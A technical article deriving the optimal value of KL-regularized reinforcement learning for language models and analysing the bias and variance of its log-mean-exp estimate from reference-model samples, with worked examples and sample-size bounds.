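# Estimating the optimal value of KL-regularized reinforcement learning from reference-model samples

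## The optimal value and how it is estimated from samples

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to imitate existing text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generates answers to prompts, each answer receives a score called its reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. For open conversation, it often comes from a second model trained on human judgments. Most versions of this training also penalize the model for drifting away from the starting model. The form of this penalty gives an exact formula, for each prompt, for the highest average reward minus penalty that any trained model could reach. Anyone who can sample from the starting model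 and score its answers can estimate this value before training begins.

### The objective

In this section, x is a prompt and y is a complete answer, including any reasoning the model writes out. A policy π is a language model, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The KL penalty measures how far π is from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref. The reward for answering x with y is r(x,y).

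The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute KL(π‖π_ref), take answers from π and average log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over them, with natural logarithms here and throughout. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is an average over answers from π. The KL coefficient β, which some papers write as η or τ, sets the price of moving away from the reference. It has the same units as the reward, so doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged, and a figure such as β = 0.1 means little until one knows the scale of the rewards.

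There are two reasons to keep the policy close to the reference model. First, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, and researchers have observed milder forms of it in translation, summarization and dialogue, where policies lost fluency and variety. Second, reward models are imperfect measures of what people want, and a policy that optimizes hard against one can exploit its mistakes.

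### The tilted policy and the ceiling

The best policy under this objective takes only a few lines to find. Write the penalty out and put everything under one average:

J(π) = E_π[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β · E_π[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))].

The expression in the inner denominator, π_ref · exp(r/β), is almost a policy. It gives every answer a non-negative weight, but the weights do not sum to 1. Their sum is the partition function,

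Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) = E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)],

with E_ref for an average over reference answers. Dividing by Z gives a proper policy, the tilted policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace π_ref · exp(r/β) by Z · π* in the objective. The factor Z comes out of the logarithm and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the highest attainable value of the objective on this prompt, the optimal value, is

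V*(x) = β log Z(x) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)].

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp et al., 2026) reaches the same identity by a longer derivation, using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and describes log Z as the theoretical ceiling on performance under the KL penalty. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei et al., 2026) proves that π* is the unique optimum when rewards are bounded. It also points out that, by this identity, any other policy falls short of the ceiling by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). A policy that gives probability to an answer the reference could never produce incurs an infinite penalty, so V* is the best value achievable with answers the reference can already produce.

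Shu and colleagues illustrate the optimal value with a two-answer case. Suppose the reference gives a right answer (reward 1) and a wrong one (reward 0) with probability one half each, and take β = 1. Staying at the reference incurs no penalty and scores 0.5. Always giving the right answer yields a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 2, about 0.693, so it scores only 0.307. The tilted policy gives the right answer 73% of the time and scores log((1 + e)/2), about 0.620, which is higher than any other policy. The optimal value is therefore reward net of the penalty, not accuracy, even when rewards are 0 and 1.

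The formula predates language models. In control theory, where a controller steers a noisy system and is penalized for pushing it away from its natural motion, the minimum expected remaining cost has the same form. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) credits Kappen's 2005 work with a solution that integrates over the paths the system would follow without control. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives a sampling method for a discrete-time version, which simulates paths under a reference policy, averages their exponentiated negative costs, and takes a scaled logarithm. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula statistically, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior, which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence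 in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same identity and treats training as reducing the divergence from π*.

### Why the reference model is enough

V* depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β, so it stays fixed as the policy trains. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models instead use the current policy's average reward as a baseline, which changes with every update. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation each baseline requires. To track the current policy's value, an algorithm must either generate several answers per prompt throughout training or maintain a second network that predicts the value. To use V*, an algorithm can compute it once for every training prompt, in parallel and without gradients, using software built for fast text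 generation.

Gao (2025), a co-author of that paper, adds in an article with the same title that state transitions must be deterministic. Ordinary text generation meets this condition because the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state. The condition is not guaranteed to hold in tasks where an outside tool returns random results.

Shu and colleagues use the same separation in a method called BOLT. They sample reference answers, score them, estimate Z for each prompt and store a weight exp(r/β)/Z with each answer. They then train on the weighted dataset with ordinary supervised learning. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, extend the method to vision-language models that should answer easy questions directly and reason at length about hard ones. Generating and weighting all answers before training made their whole pipeline 2.90 times as fast as their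 reproduction of GRPO, a common method that keeps sampling from the current policy.

There is an obvious worry about Z. It is a sum over every answer the model could write, and no computer can enumerate those. Many methods for fitting π* avoid the sum by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so that Z cancels. But the sum is less forbidding than it looks. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, regroup it by reward: all answers with reward r carry the same factor exp(r/β), so one can add up their probabilities first. Writing P_ref(r|x) for the probability that a reference answer earns reward r,

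Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) · exp(r/β).

The terms can be regrouped this way because the set of possible answers is countably infinite and every term is non-negative. The sum over texts then becomes an average over the one-dimensional distribution of rewards for the reference model's answers. This average is the moment generating function of the reward, evaluated at 1/β.

Two prompts whose reference answers have the same distribution of rewards have the same optimal value, even if the answers themselves differ. When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, Z = (1 − p) + p · exp(1/β), where the pass rate p is the probability that one reference answer is correct. How hard Z is to estimate depends on the shape of the reward distribution, especially its upper end, where the exponential gives rare high rewards a very large weight. The length and vocabulary of the answers affect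 this difficulty only through the rewards.

### The log-mean-exp estimate

Since Z is an average over reference answers, the natural estimate replaces it with the average over a sample. For N independent answers with rewards r_1, …, r_N, the log-mean-exp estimate is

V̂(x) = β log((1/N) · Σ_i exp(r_i/β)).

This formula often fails when computed exactly as written. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, give the largest exponents that standard number formats can handle as about 710 in double precision, 88.7 in single precision and 11 in half precision. A reward of 1 with β = 0.001 requires computing exp(1000), which overflows in all three. In half precision, the same reward overflows even at β = 0.05. Coefficients as small as 0.001 are used in practice; Matrenok and colleagues obtained their best results on general chat with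 β = 0.0003. Rewards that are very negative relative to β cause underflow instead. If every answer scores −1 at β = 0.001, each exponential rounds to zero and the computer returns minus infinity, although the correct result is −1.

The remedy is to subtract the largest reward first and add it back at the end, which changes nothing mathematically. The full procedure is:

1. Sample N answers to the prompt from the reference policy.
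2. Score each answer to get r_1, …, r_N, and note the largest, r_max.
3. Subtract r_max from every reward and divide by β. All the results are now zero or negative.
4. Exponentiate them and take the average.
5. Take the logarithm of the average, multiply by β, and add r_max.

After the shift, the largest exponential equals 1, so nothing can overflow. Some small terms may round to zero, but their effect on a sum of at least 1 would be negligible. Blanchard and colleagues analyzed the rounding errors and found the shifted formula about as accurate as the unshifted one. Standard library functions such as SciPy's logsumexp apply the shift but return the log of a sum, so the user has to subtract log N to get the log of the mean.

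The answers in step 1 must be sampled from π_ref. If they come from another distribution q, because someone changed the sampling temperature or filtered the answers, the plain average estimates a different quantity, and each term must be multiplied by π_ref/q. Lin and colleagues use a reference that is an equal mixture of a fast model and a slow one, but 70% of their stored answers come from the fast model. They correct for this by averaging the exponentials for each model separately and then combining the two averages with equal weight.

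For example, four answers might have rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with β = 0.5. Subtracting the largest reward from each and dividing by β gives 0, −0.8, −1.6 and −1.6. The exponentials of these are 1, 0.449, 0.202 and 0.202, and their average is 0.463. The logarithm of that average is −0.769. Multiplying it by β gives −0.385, and adding back the largest reward gives V̂ = 0.615.

We can check this value against the objective. If the four answers are the only possible ones and each has reference probability one quarter, the tilted policy gives them probabilities proportional to the exponentials: 0.540, 0.242, 0.109 and 0.109. Its expected reward is 0.729 and its KL divergence from the uniform reference is 0.227, so the objective is 0.729 − 0.5 × 0.227 = 0.615, the same value as before.

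### Between the mean and the maximum

The mean reward in this example is 0.5 and the largest is 1.0, and the estimate falls between them. It always does, and so does V* itself. The reference policy pays no penalty and earns its own mean reward, so the optimum cannot be lower than that. At the other end, no policy can earn more than the highest reward available, and the penalty only takes away. Where the value falls within this range depends on β, as the same four rewards show:

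| β | V̂ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | 0.615 |
| 0.1 | 0.863 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 |

Asadi and Littman (2016) studied this function in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* under the name "mellowmax", with a parameter ω that corresponds to 1/β. They proved that it approaches the mean of its inputs as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero. For right-or-wrong rewards, Gao notes that the estimate approaches the fraction of sampled answers that are correct at large β. At small β it approaches pass@N, which is 1 if at least one of the N answers is correct and 0 otherwise.

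Asadi and Littman also proved that the function never magnifies errors in its inputs. If a scoring model's rewards are each off by at most 0.05, V̂ changes by at most 0.05 for any β. V̂ still varies with which answers are sampled, and on average it falls below V* because the logarithm is concave.

Optimal-advantage regression subtracts V̂ from the reward of each new answer and trains the policy to fit β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model to this difference. Value-guided decoding uses estimates of the same kind of value for partly written answers to guide the choice of the next words, without changing the model's weights.

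## Why the estimate is too low on average

The log-mean-exp estimate takes an average and then a logarithm, and only the logarithm introduces a systematic error. The weight of an answer with reward r is w = exp(r/β), so Z = E_ref[w]. The average weight over N samples is Ẑ = (1/N) · Σ_i w_i. If the answers come from the unmodified reference policy, each w_i has mean Z, so Ẑ also has mean Z for any N.

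The logarithm is concave: it falls more steeply below any point than it rises above it. Suppose Z is 1 and Ẑ comes out as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The two logarithms are −0.693 and 0.405, and they average −0.144, although log Z is 0. Jensen's inequality makes this general. For any positive random quantity, the average of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z, and therefore E[V̂] ≤ V*.

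The two sides are equal only if Ẑ never varies, which happens when all reference answers to the prompt earn the same reward. Otherwise V̂ is too low on average, by an amount called the Jensen bias.

Much of what follows comes from two older fields that use the same estimator. In machine learning, a model with hidden variables assigns each data point a probability that is an average over those variables. This average is usually impractical to compute exactly, so researchers estimate its logarithm from samples. In physics, the free energy difference between two states of a system equals −kT · log E[exp(−W/kT)], where W is the work measured in one run of an experiment and kT is the temperature in energy units. Replacing −W with the reward and kT with β gives −V*, so physicists' estimates are too high on average, whereas V̂ is too low.

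### The bias with one sample

With a single answer, the exponential and the logarithm undo each other and V̂ is just that answer's reward. Its average is E_ref[r], the reference model's mean reward. The Jensen bias at N = 1 is therefore V* − E_ref[r], and the identity J(π) = V* − β · KL(π‖π*) gives it a second form. At π = π_ref the objective is just E_ref[r], so

V* − E_ref[r] = β · KL(π_ref‖π*).

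In the earlier four-answer example with β = 0.5, the optimal value is 0.615 and the mean reward is 0.5, so the one-sample bias is 0.115. On average, a one-sample estimate leaves out everything that training could gain on the prompt.

The bias is also a KL divergence at larger N, as *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (Domke and Sheldon, 2018) proved for hidden-variable models. A resampled list is made by drawing N reference answers, picking one with probability proportional to its weight, and moving it to the front. An ideal list has an answer from π* at the front, followed by N − 1 reference answers. The Jensen bias equals β times the KL divergence of the resampled list from the ideal one. At N = 1, the resampled list is one ordinary reference answer, and the formula reduces to the one above.

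Domke and Sheldon also showed that the distribution of the picked answer alone is at least as close to π* as the distributions of the whole lists are to each other. So if the bias is small compared with β, picking one of N reference answers by weight comes close to sampling from the tilted policy.

### More samples never make it worse

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proved that the bias can only shrink as N grows. They were training a neural network with hidden variables to model images, and their training objective was the expected logarithm of an average of k weights. The proof needs only Jensen's inequality and some bookkeeping. With three weights, it runs as follows:

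1. The average of three weights equals the average of the three pair averages, because every weight appears in two of the three pairs.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of that average is at least the average of the three pairs' logarithms.
3. Each pair is an independent sample of size two, so the expected logarithm for a pair is E[log Ẑ] at N = 2.
4. Taking expectations, E[log Ẑ] at N = 3 is at least E[log Ẑ] at N = 2.

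The same steps work for any two different sample sizes. Burda and colleagues also show, by the law of large numbers, that the bias goes to zero as the sample size grows if the weights have an upper limit, as they do when rewards are bounded.

*Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim, 2011) gives the corresponding chain of inequalities for free energies, in which the bias is largest with a single measurement. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, this means that the Jensen bias never exceeds its single-sample value, β · KL(π_ref‖π*), however the rewards are distributed.

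Computing V̂ once from 32 answers gives less bias than computing it on four groups of eight and averaging the results, because that average still has the bias of N = 8. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derives a bound on the mean squared error for this trade-off, and for a fixed total number of samples the bound is lowest when a single estimate uses them all.

### How the bias and the spread fall with N

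To find the size of the bias at large N, write Ẑ = Z · (1 + ε), where ε is the relative error of the sample average. Its mean is zero. Its variance is CV²/N, where the relative variance CV² is the variance of w divided by Z². For small ε,

log Ẑ = log Z + log(1 + ε) ≈ log Z + ε − ε²/2.

Averaging removes the ε term and leaves −CV²/(2N) from the squared one. For the variance of log Ẑ the ε term matters most, and it contributes CV²/N. Multiplying by β, or by β² for the variance, gives

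E[V̂] ≈ V* − β · CV²/(2N) and Var[V̂] ≈ β² · CV²/N.

In the four-answer example, CV² is 0.495. For small N, we can compute the exact figures by listing every possible sample. The table shows them alongside the approximations.

| N | Average V̂ | Exact bias | Approximate bias | Exact standard deviation | Approximate standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.332 | 0.352 |
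| 2 | 0.551 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.583 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.185 | 0.176 |

The approximation is good here even at N = 1, because no answer in this example is both rare and heavily weighted.

For a single prompt, the standard deviation falls as 1/√N and the bias as 1/N, so quadrupling the number of answers halves the random error and quarters the bias. The ratio of bias to standard deviation is approximately CV/(2√N), so the random error is larger once N exceeds CV²/4, and the approximation is only reliable for N well above that. At N = 4 in the table, the standard deviation is between five and six times the bias. Averaging over thousands of prompts largely cancels the random errors but not the biases, which are all downward.

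The two formulas also imply that the bias is approximately Var[V̂]/(2β). Zuckerman and Woolf, in *Theory of Systematic Computational Error in Free Energy Differences*, call this a universal law because it holds at large N for every distribution of weights with finite variance. At N = 4 in the table, the variance is 0.034 and 2β is 1, so the formula gives a bias of 0.034, while the exact bias is 0.033.

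### What the relative variance measures

CV² has a meaning in terms of policies. By the definition of the tilted policy, the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) equals w/Z. The average of this ratio over reference answers is 1, and its variance is CV². Statisticians call that variance the chi-squared divergence of π* from π_ref:

χ²(π*‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π*/π_ref − 1)²] = Var_ref(w)/Z² = CV².

Domke and Sheldon point out the same link for hidden-variable models. For a given β, the optimal value is therefore harder to estimate accurately the more the optimal policy differs from the reference model.

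The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL. Suppose the tilted policy keeps only a fraction q of the reference model's output and leaves the proportions within that fraction unchanged. The ratio π*/π_ref is then 1/q on the answers it keeps and 0 on all others, so KL(π*‖π_ref) is log(1/q) and the chi-squared divergence, CV², is 1/q − 1. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the KL divergence from 2.3 to 4.6 but raises CV² from 9 to 99, so a given relative error in Ẑ requires 11 times as many samples.

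No weight exceeds exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest available reward, so the relative variance CV² is at most exp((r_max − V*)/β) − 1. CV² can therefore be large only when V* is several multiples of β below r_max.

### Who proved the expansion, and under what conditions

The derivation above drops all terms beyond ε². This needs justification because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as Ẑ goes to zero, so a few very unlucky samples could in principle drag the average down by more than the formula allows. *On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc and colleagues, 2025) reviews the proofs. Maddison and colleagues (2017) gave one that assumes the sixth central moment of the weights, E[(w − Z)⁶], is finite. Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, treated the average logarithm as an estimate with a bias of order 1/N, which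 makes it possible to correct the bias. According to Cherief-Abdellatif and colleagues, Nowozin's proof requires all moments to be finite.

Domke and Sheldon proved under weaker conditions that N · (log Z − E[log Ẑ]) tends to CV²/2. Their result holds whenever some moment of the weights slightly above the second is finite and the average of 1/Ẑ stays bounded as N grows. The second condition limits how often Ẑ falls near zero. Bounded rewards satisfy both conditions, since every weight then lies between two fixed positive numbers.

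Unbounded rewards can give the weights infinite variance. Zuckerman and Woolf derived how the bias behaves in this case when the mean is still finite. If the probability density of w falls off as w^−(1+α) for large w, with α between 1 and 2, the bias shrinks only as N^−(α−1). Rewards with an ordinary exponential tail can produce such weights. If the chance of a reward above t falls as exp(−λt), then α = λβ. CV² is infinite when β is 2/λ or less. When β is 1/λ or less, Z is also infinite and the optimal value does not exist.

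All these results concern the limit of many samples. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that holds at every N, for a training method that fixes one estimate of log Z per prompt beforehand. They keep the squared term of the Taylor series in its exact form, (Ẑ − Z)²/(2ξ²), where ξ is some number between Z and Ẑ, and replace ξ by a, the smallest weight any answer can have. The Jensen bias is then at most

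β · Var_ref(w)/(2N · a²).

Their rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 for an unreadable one, so a = 1. Their main experiments use 24 reference answers per prompt. The bound confirms the 1/N rate, but it can be much larger than the true bias because it has a² where the expansion has Z². In the four-answer example with N = 4, the bound is 0.163 and the exact bias is 0.033. The one-sample bias, which is also an upper bound at any N, is 0.115.

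### Overestimates have a limit and underestimates do not

The average error hides a strong asymmetry. Ẑ is never negative and has mean Z, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds Z/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β, as Burda and colleagues do for the case β = 1, gives

V̂ ≤ V* + β log(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the estimate is at most 3β too high with probability at least 95%. This holds for any number of samples and any reward distribution with a finite Z. At β = 0.001, for example, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 0.003 too high.

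No similar bound limits underestimates. For example, consider a prompt where one reference answer in a thousand earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, with β = 0.1. The rare answer has a weight of about 22,026, and the others each have a weight of 1. Z is 23.0, of which the rare answer contributes 22.0, and V* is 0.314. Eight samples miss the rare answer 99.2% of the time, and V̂ is then exactly 0. In the other 0.8% of cases, V̂ is about 0.79, well above V*. Markov's inequality limits the probability of an overestimate that large to 0.84%, so the bound is nearly tight in this example.

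With β = 0.01 instead, eight samples miss the rare answer just as often, but V* is 0.931. The usual underestimate rises from about 3β to 93β. No multiple of β that depends only on δ can bound the underestimate in all such cases.

In physics, Jarzynski's *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* attributes the poor convergence of exponential averages to rare realizations that dominate them. Suárez and colleagues identify these as configurations typical of the system's final equilibrium, whereas the experimenter samples from the initial one. The correspondence with language models is exact, because the share of Z that comes from any set of answers is the probability of that set under π*. In the example with β = 0.1, π* gives the rare answer 96% of the time, so a sample without that answer misses 96% of Z.

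"Importance Weighted Autoencoders" (Burda et al.) also bounds the scatter of the estimate around its own average. In the units used here, the mean absolute deviation of V̂ is at most 2β plus twice the Jensen bias. Taking the logarithm therefore protects the estimate from the enormous variance that averages of weights often have, but the estimate can still be too low. In the example, repeated batches of eight answers would nearly always give 0, which is 0.314 below the true value.

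### When the expansion fails

The expansion assumes that the relative error of Ẑ is small, which requires N to be well above CV². Zuckerman and Woolf's next term is β · (9 · CV⁴ − 4γ)/(12N²), where γ is the third central moment of the weights divided by Z³. When a rare answer dominates Z, γ is about as large as CV⁴, so the ratio of this term to the leading term is of order CV²/N. When CV²/N is near 1 or above, all the terms of the series are comparable in size, so truncating it is not justified.

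The formula can then be badly wrong, as the one-in-a-thousand prompt shows. With β = 0.1, its CV² is about 914, and the expansion predicts a bias of 5.7 at N = 8, although no answer earns more than 1. By the monotonicity result, the bias cannot exceed its one-sample value of 0.313. The exact bias at N = 8 is 0.307, only slightly lower than with one sample. Reducing CV²/N to 0.1 would take roughly 9,000 answers to this prompt. Brantley and colleagues accordingly claim only that the bias shrinks quickly with N where the reference model's chance of a correct answer stays above some positive minimum.

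The estimate can fail even when no single answer has an exceptionally high reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then CV² = exp(s²/β²) − 1, which is 1.7 when s equals β, 54 when s is twice β, and about 8,100 when s is three times β. Zuckerman and Woolf simulated these widths and found that for the wide distributions, the expansion describes the bias only at very large N. At smaller N, the bias falls so slowly that one could easily mistake the curve for a different power of N. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with s²/β².

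The sample may not reveal that the estimate is too low. One check is to estimate CV² from the N weights and see whether it is well below N. But if all eight answers earned 0, the estimated CV² is 0, and so is the variance across repeated batches that the universal law would convert into a bias. Both checks give their most reassuring results when the sample has missed the answers that make up most of Z. A large estimated CV² is good evidence of trouble, but a small one is reassuring only if there is another reason to think the reference model has no rare high-scoring answers to the prompt.

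## What the KL coefficient does when answers are right or wrong

When a program marks each answer 1 or 0, the estimate V̂ depends only on β and on how many of the N answers are correct. The Jensen bias is then a finite sum that can be computed exactly. V̂ rises gradually with the number of correct answers when β is moderate, but depends almost entirely on whether any answer is correct when β is small.

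### The limits at large and small β

As the earlier example with four rewards illustrated, V̂ tends to the sample mean at large β and to the sample maximum at small β. Brantley and colleagues prove both limits. For small β, they take the largest sampled reward m out of the average, as in the calculation that avoids overflow:

V̂ = m + β log((1/N) · Σ_i exp((r_i − m)/β)).

Every exponential is at most 1 and at least one equals 1, so their average lies between 1/N and 1. V̂ therefore lies between m − β log N and m, and it approaches m as β goes to zero. For large β, let t = 1/β, so that V̂ is the logarithm of the average of exp(t·r_i), divided by t. As β grows, the logarithm and t both go to zero, and by L'Hôpital's rule V̂ approaches the ratio of their derivatives at t = 0, which is the sample mean. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses the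 same estimate and describes the role of β as smoothing.

At large β, the optimal value V* similarly approaches a limit, the reference policy's mean reward. The next term is the reward variance divided by 2β, with the true variance for V* and the sample variance for V̂. The variance of a sample of N is on average only (N − 1)/N of the true variance, so the Jensen bias at large β is about Var_ref(r)/(2βN), which soon becomes negligible.

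At small β, V̂ and V* part company. Let r_top be the highest reward that any reference answer can earn, and ρ the probability of earning it. Those answers alone contribute ρ · exp(r_top/β) to Z, so

r_top + β log ρ ≤ V* ≤ r_top.

As β falls, V* approaches r_top no matter how small ρ is. If only one reference answer in a million is correct, V* at β = 0.001 is still at least 0.986, but a sample of ordinary size will give a V̂ of 0.

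The order of the limits therefore matters. As N grows with β fixed, V̂ converges to V*. Ritter and colleagues note that for 0/1 rewards this requires only a non-zero chance of a correct answer. If β instead falls to zero while N stays fixed, V̂ converges to the best of the N sampled rewards, and the Jensen bias converges to r_top minus the average of that best reward.

When β is small, V* is also sensitive to mistakes in the checker. If the reference model can't solve a problem but the checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand of its answers, V* at β = 0.001 is 0.993.

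### The closed form for two rewards

Among N answers of which a fraction p̂ is correct, the correct ones have weight exp(1/β) and the others have weight 1. The estimate is therefore

V̂ = β log(1 − p̂ + p̂ · exp(1/β)),

and replacing p̂ with the pass rate p gives V*. Write f for this function, so that V̂ = f(p̂) and V* = f(p). It is 0 at a pass rate of 0 and 1 at a pass rate of 1, and it rises along a concave curve between them. Since p̂ is an unbiased estimate of p, the whole Jensen bias comes from the bend in this curve. At large β the curve is almost a straight line. At small β it rises almost vertically from 0 and then runs nearly flat, just below 1.

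If a grader gives −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one, the problem is the same as with 0/1 rewards and half the β, apart from a change of scale.

The pass rate does not depend on β, so one set of scored answers gives V̂ at every β. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this when it trains a network to predict the rewards that follow from a partly written answer. For 0/1 rewards, the network can output just a probability of success, and users can choose β after training.

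With eight answers, V̂ can take only nine values. The table lists some of them.

| Correct answers out of 8 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.477 | 0.861 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.717 | 0.931 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.5, the first correct answer adds 0.294 to V̂ and the second adds another 0.184. At β = 0.001, the first correct answer adds 0.998 and the other seven together add the remaining 0.002. At this smaller β, V̂ is within 0.0021 of pass@8.

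The closed form also gives the relative variance of the weights:

CV² = p(1 − p) · (exp(1/β) − 1)² / Z², with Z = 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1).

Because Z is larger than p · (exp(1/β) − 1), CV² is always below (1 − p)/p. As β falls, CV² approaches this bound, which is 9 for a pass rate of 0.1, so the number of answers needed to estimate Z to a given relative accuracy levels off. With normally distributed rewards, CV² grows without limit as β falls.

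### A prompt that the reference solves one time in ten

Take p = 0.1 and N = 8. The number of correct answers k follows a binomial distribution, so the average estimate is

E[V̂] = Σ_k C(8, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(8−k) · f(k/8),

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight answers are correct. The next table compares this exact average with V*, and the exact bias with the 1/N expansion, β · CV²/(2N).

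| β | V* | Average V̂ | Exact bias | Bias from the expansion | Standard deviation of V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.207 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.466 | 0.304 | 0.056 | 0.406 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.568 | 0.429 | 0.0006 | 0.494 |

Brantley and colleagues use both the first and last values of β in one training recipe. They estimate the optimal value from eight answers with β = 0.5, then train the policy with β = 0.001. Hugging Face's *A2PO*, which documents an open-source version of the method, has the same numbers in its usage example. On this prompt the optimal value is 0.247 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001, so an accurate estimate of the first is far from the second. The larger coefficient makes the estimate steadier, which is the reason Brantley and colleagues give for using it.

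At β = 0.5 the expansion overstates the bias by 7%. At β = 0.1 it gives less than a fifth of the true bias, and at β = 0.001 it is too small by a factor of more than 700. The predicted bias also shrinks in proportion to β, because CV² levels off near 9, whereas the true bias grows as β falls. The alternative formula Var[V̂]/(2β) is close at β = 0.5, where it gives 0.039, but overstates the bias at β = 0.1, where it gives 0.82, more than V* itself.

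The cause is the outcome in which all eight answers are wrong, which has probability 0.9^8, or 43%. V̂ is then 0 and falls short by the whole of V*. Separating this outcome from the rest gives an exact formula:

Jensen bias = (1 − p)^N · V* − (average of V̂ − V* over samples with a correct answer, times their probability).

At β = 0.5, the all-wrong samples contribute 0.106 to the bias, and the other samples offset most of this (0.066) by overestimating V*. At β = 0.1, the contribution is 0.331 and the offset is 0.027. At β = 0.001, the offset is only 0.0003 and V* is nearly 1, so the bias is almost exactly (1 − p)^N.

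β also affects which prompts have the largest bias. With β = 0.5 and eight answers, the bias peaks at about 0.043, at a pass rate near 0.16. Harder prompts have a smaller bias because their optimal value is small. At p = 0.01, V* is 0.031 and the bias is 0.008. With β = 0.001, however, the bias at the same pass rate is 0.92.

At small β, the bias also falls differently with N. For p = 0.1 and β = 0.001, it is 0.429 with 8 answers, 0.185 with 16, 0.034 with 32 and about 0.001 with 64. Going from 8 to 32 answers divides it by more than 12, whereas a 1/N law would divide it by 4. The expansion describes the bias only once (1 − p)^N is well below β(1 − p)/(2pN). In this example, the two terms are equal at about 95 answers, where both are below 0.0001.

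### How many answers it takes to see a correct one

At small β, the practical question is therefore how many answers a prompt needs before at least one is likely to be correct. All N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most exp(−pN). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ log(1/δ)/p.

For δ = 0.05, this is 30 answers at p = 0.1, 300 at p = 0.01 and about 3,000 at p = 0.001. The number does not depend on β, although β determines how much a miss matters.

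When β is small, one correct answer is enough for a good estimate. If k of the N answers are correct and k is at least 1, V̂ lies between 1 − β log N and 1. V* lies between 1 − β log(1/p) and 1, so the two differ by at most β times the larger of log N and log(1/p). For p = 0.1, N = 8 and β = 0.001, this bound is 0.0023. At β = 0.5 it is 1.15, which is too loose to be useful, and a good estimate then requires p̂ to be accurate, not just positive.

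A training set has many prompts, and each gives the sample another chance to miss. By the union bound, the probability that at least one event in a list happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With M prompts whose pass rates are all at least p_min, the probability that any prompt goes without a correct answer is at most M · (1 − p_min)^N. To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

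N ≥ log(M/δ)/p_min.

The number of answers needed per question to find at least one correct answer to every question grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, so it depends largely on the hardest question's pass rate. Brantley and colleagues train on 7,500 questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. If every question had a pass rate of at least 0.1, sampling 120 answers per question would give at least a 95% chance of finding a correct answer to all of them. That is 900,000 answers in total, compared with the 60,000 they sample at eight per question. If the minimum pass rate were 0.01, about 1,200 answers per question would be needed.

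Eight answers per prompt can still be enough for most prompts when few are hard. The expected number of prompts with no correct answer is the sum of (1 − p)^N over the training set, where p is a prompt's pass rate and N is the number of answers sampled for it. If all 7,500 prompts had a pass rate of 0.1, about 3,230 would have no correct answer among eight. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^8 would be 1/9, and about 830 prompts would have no correct answer.

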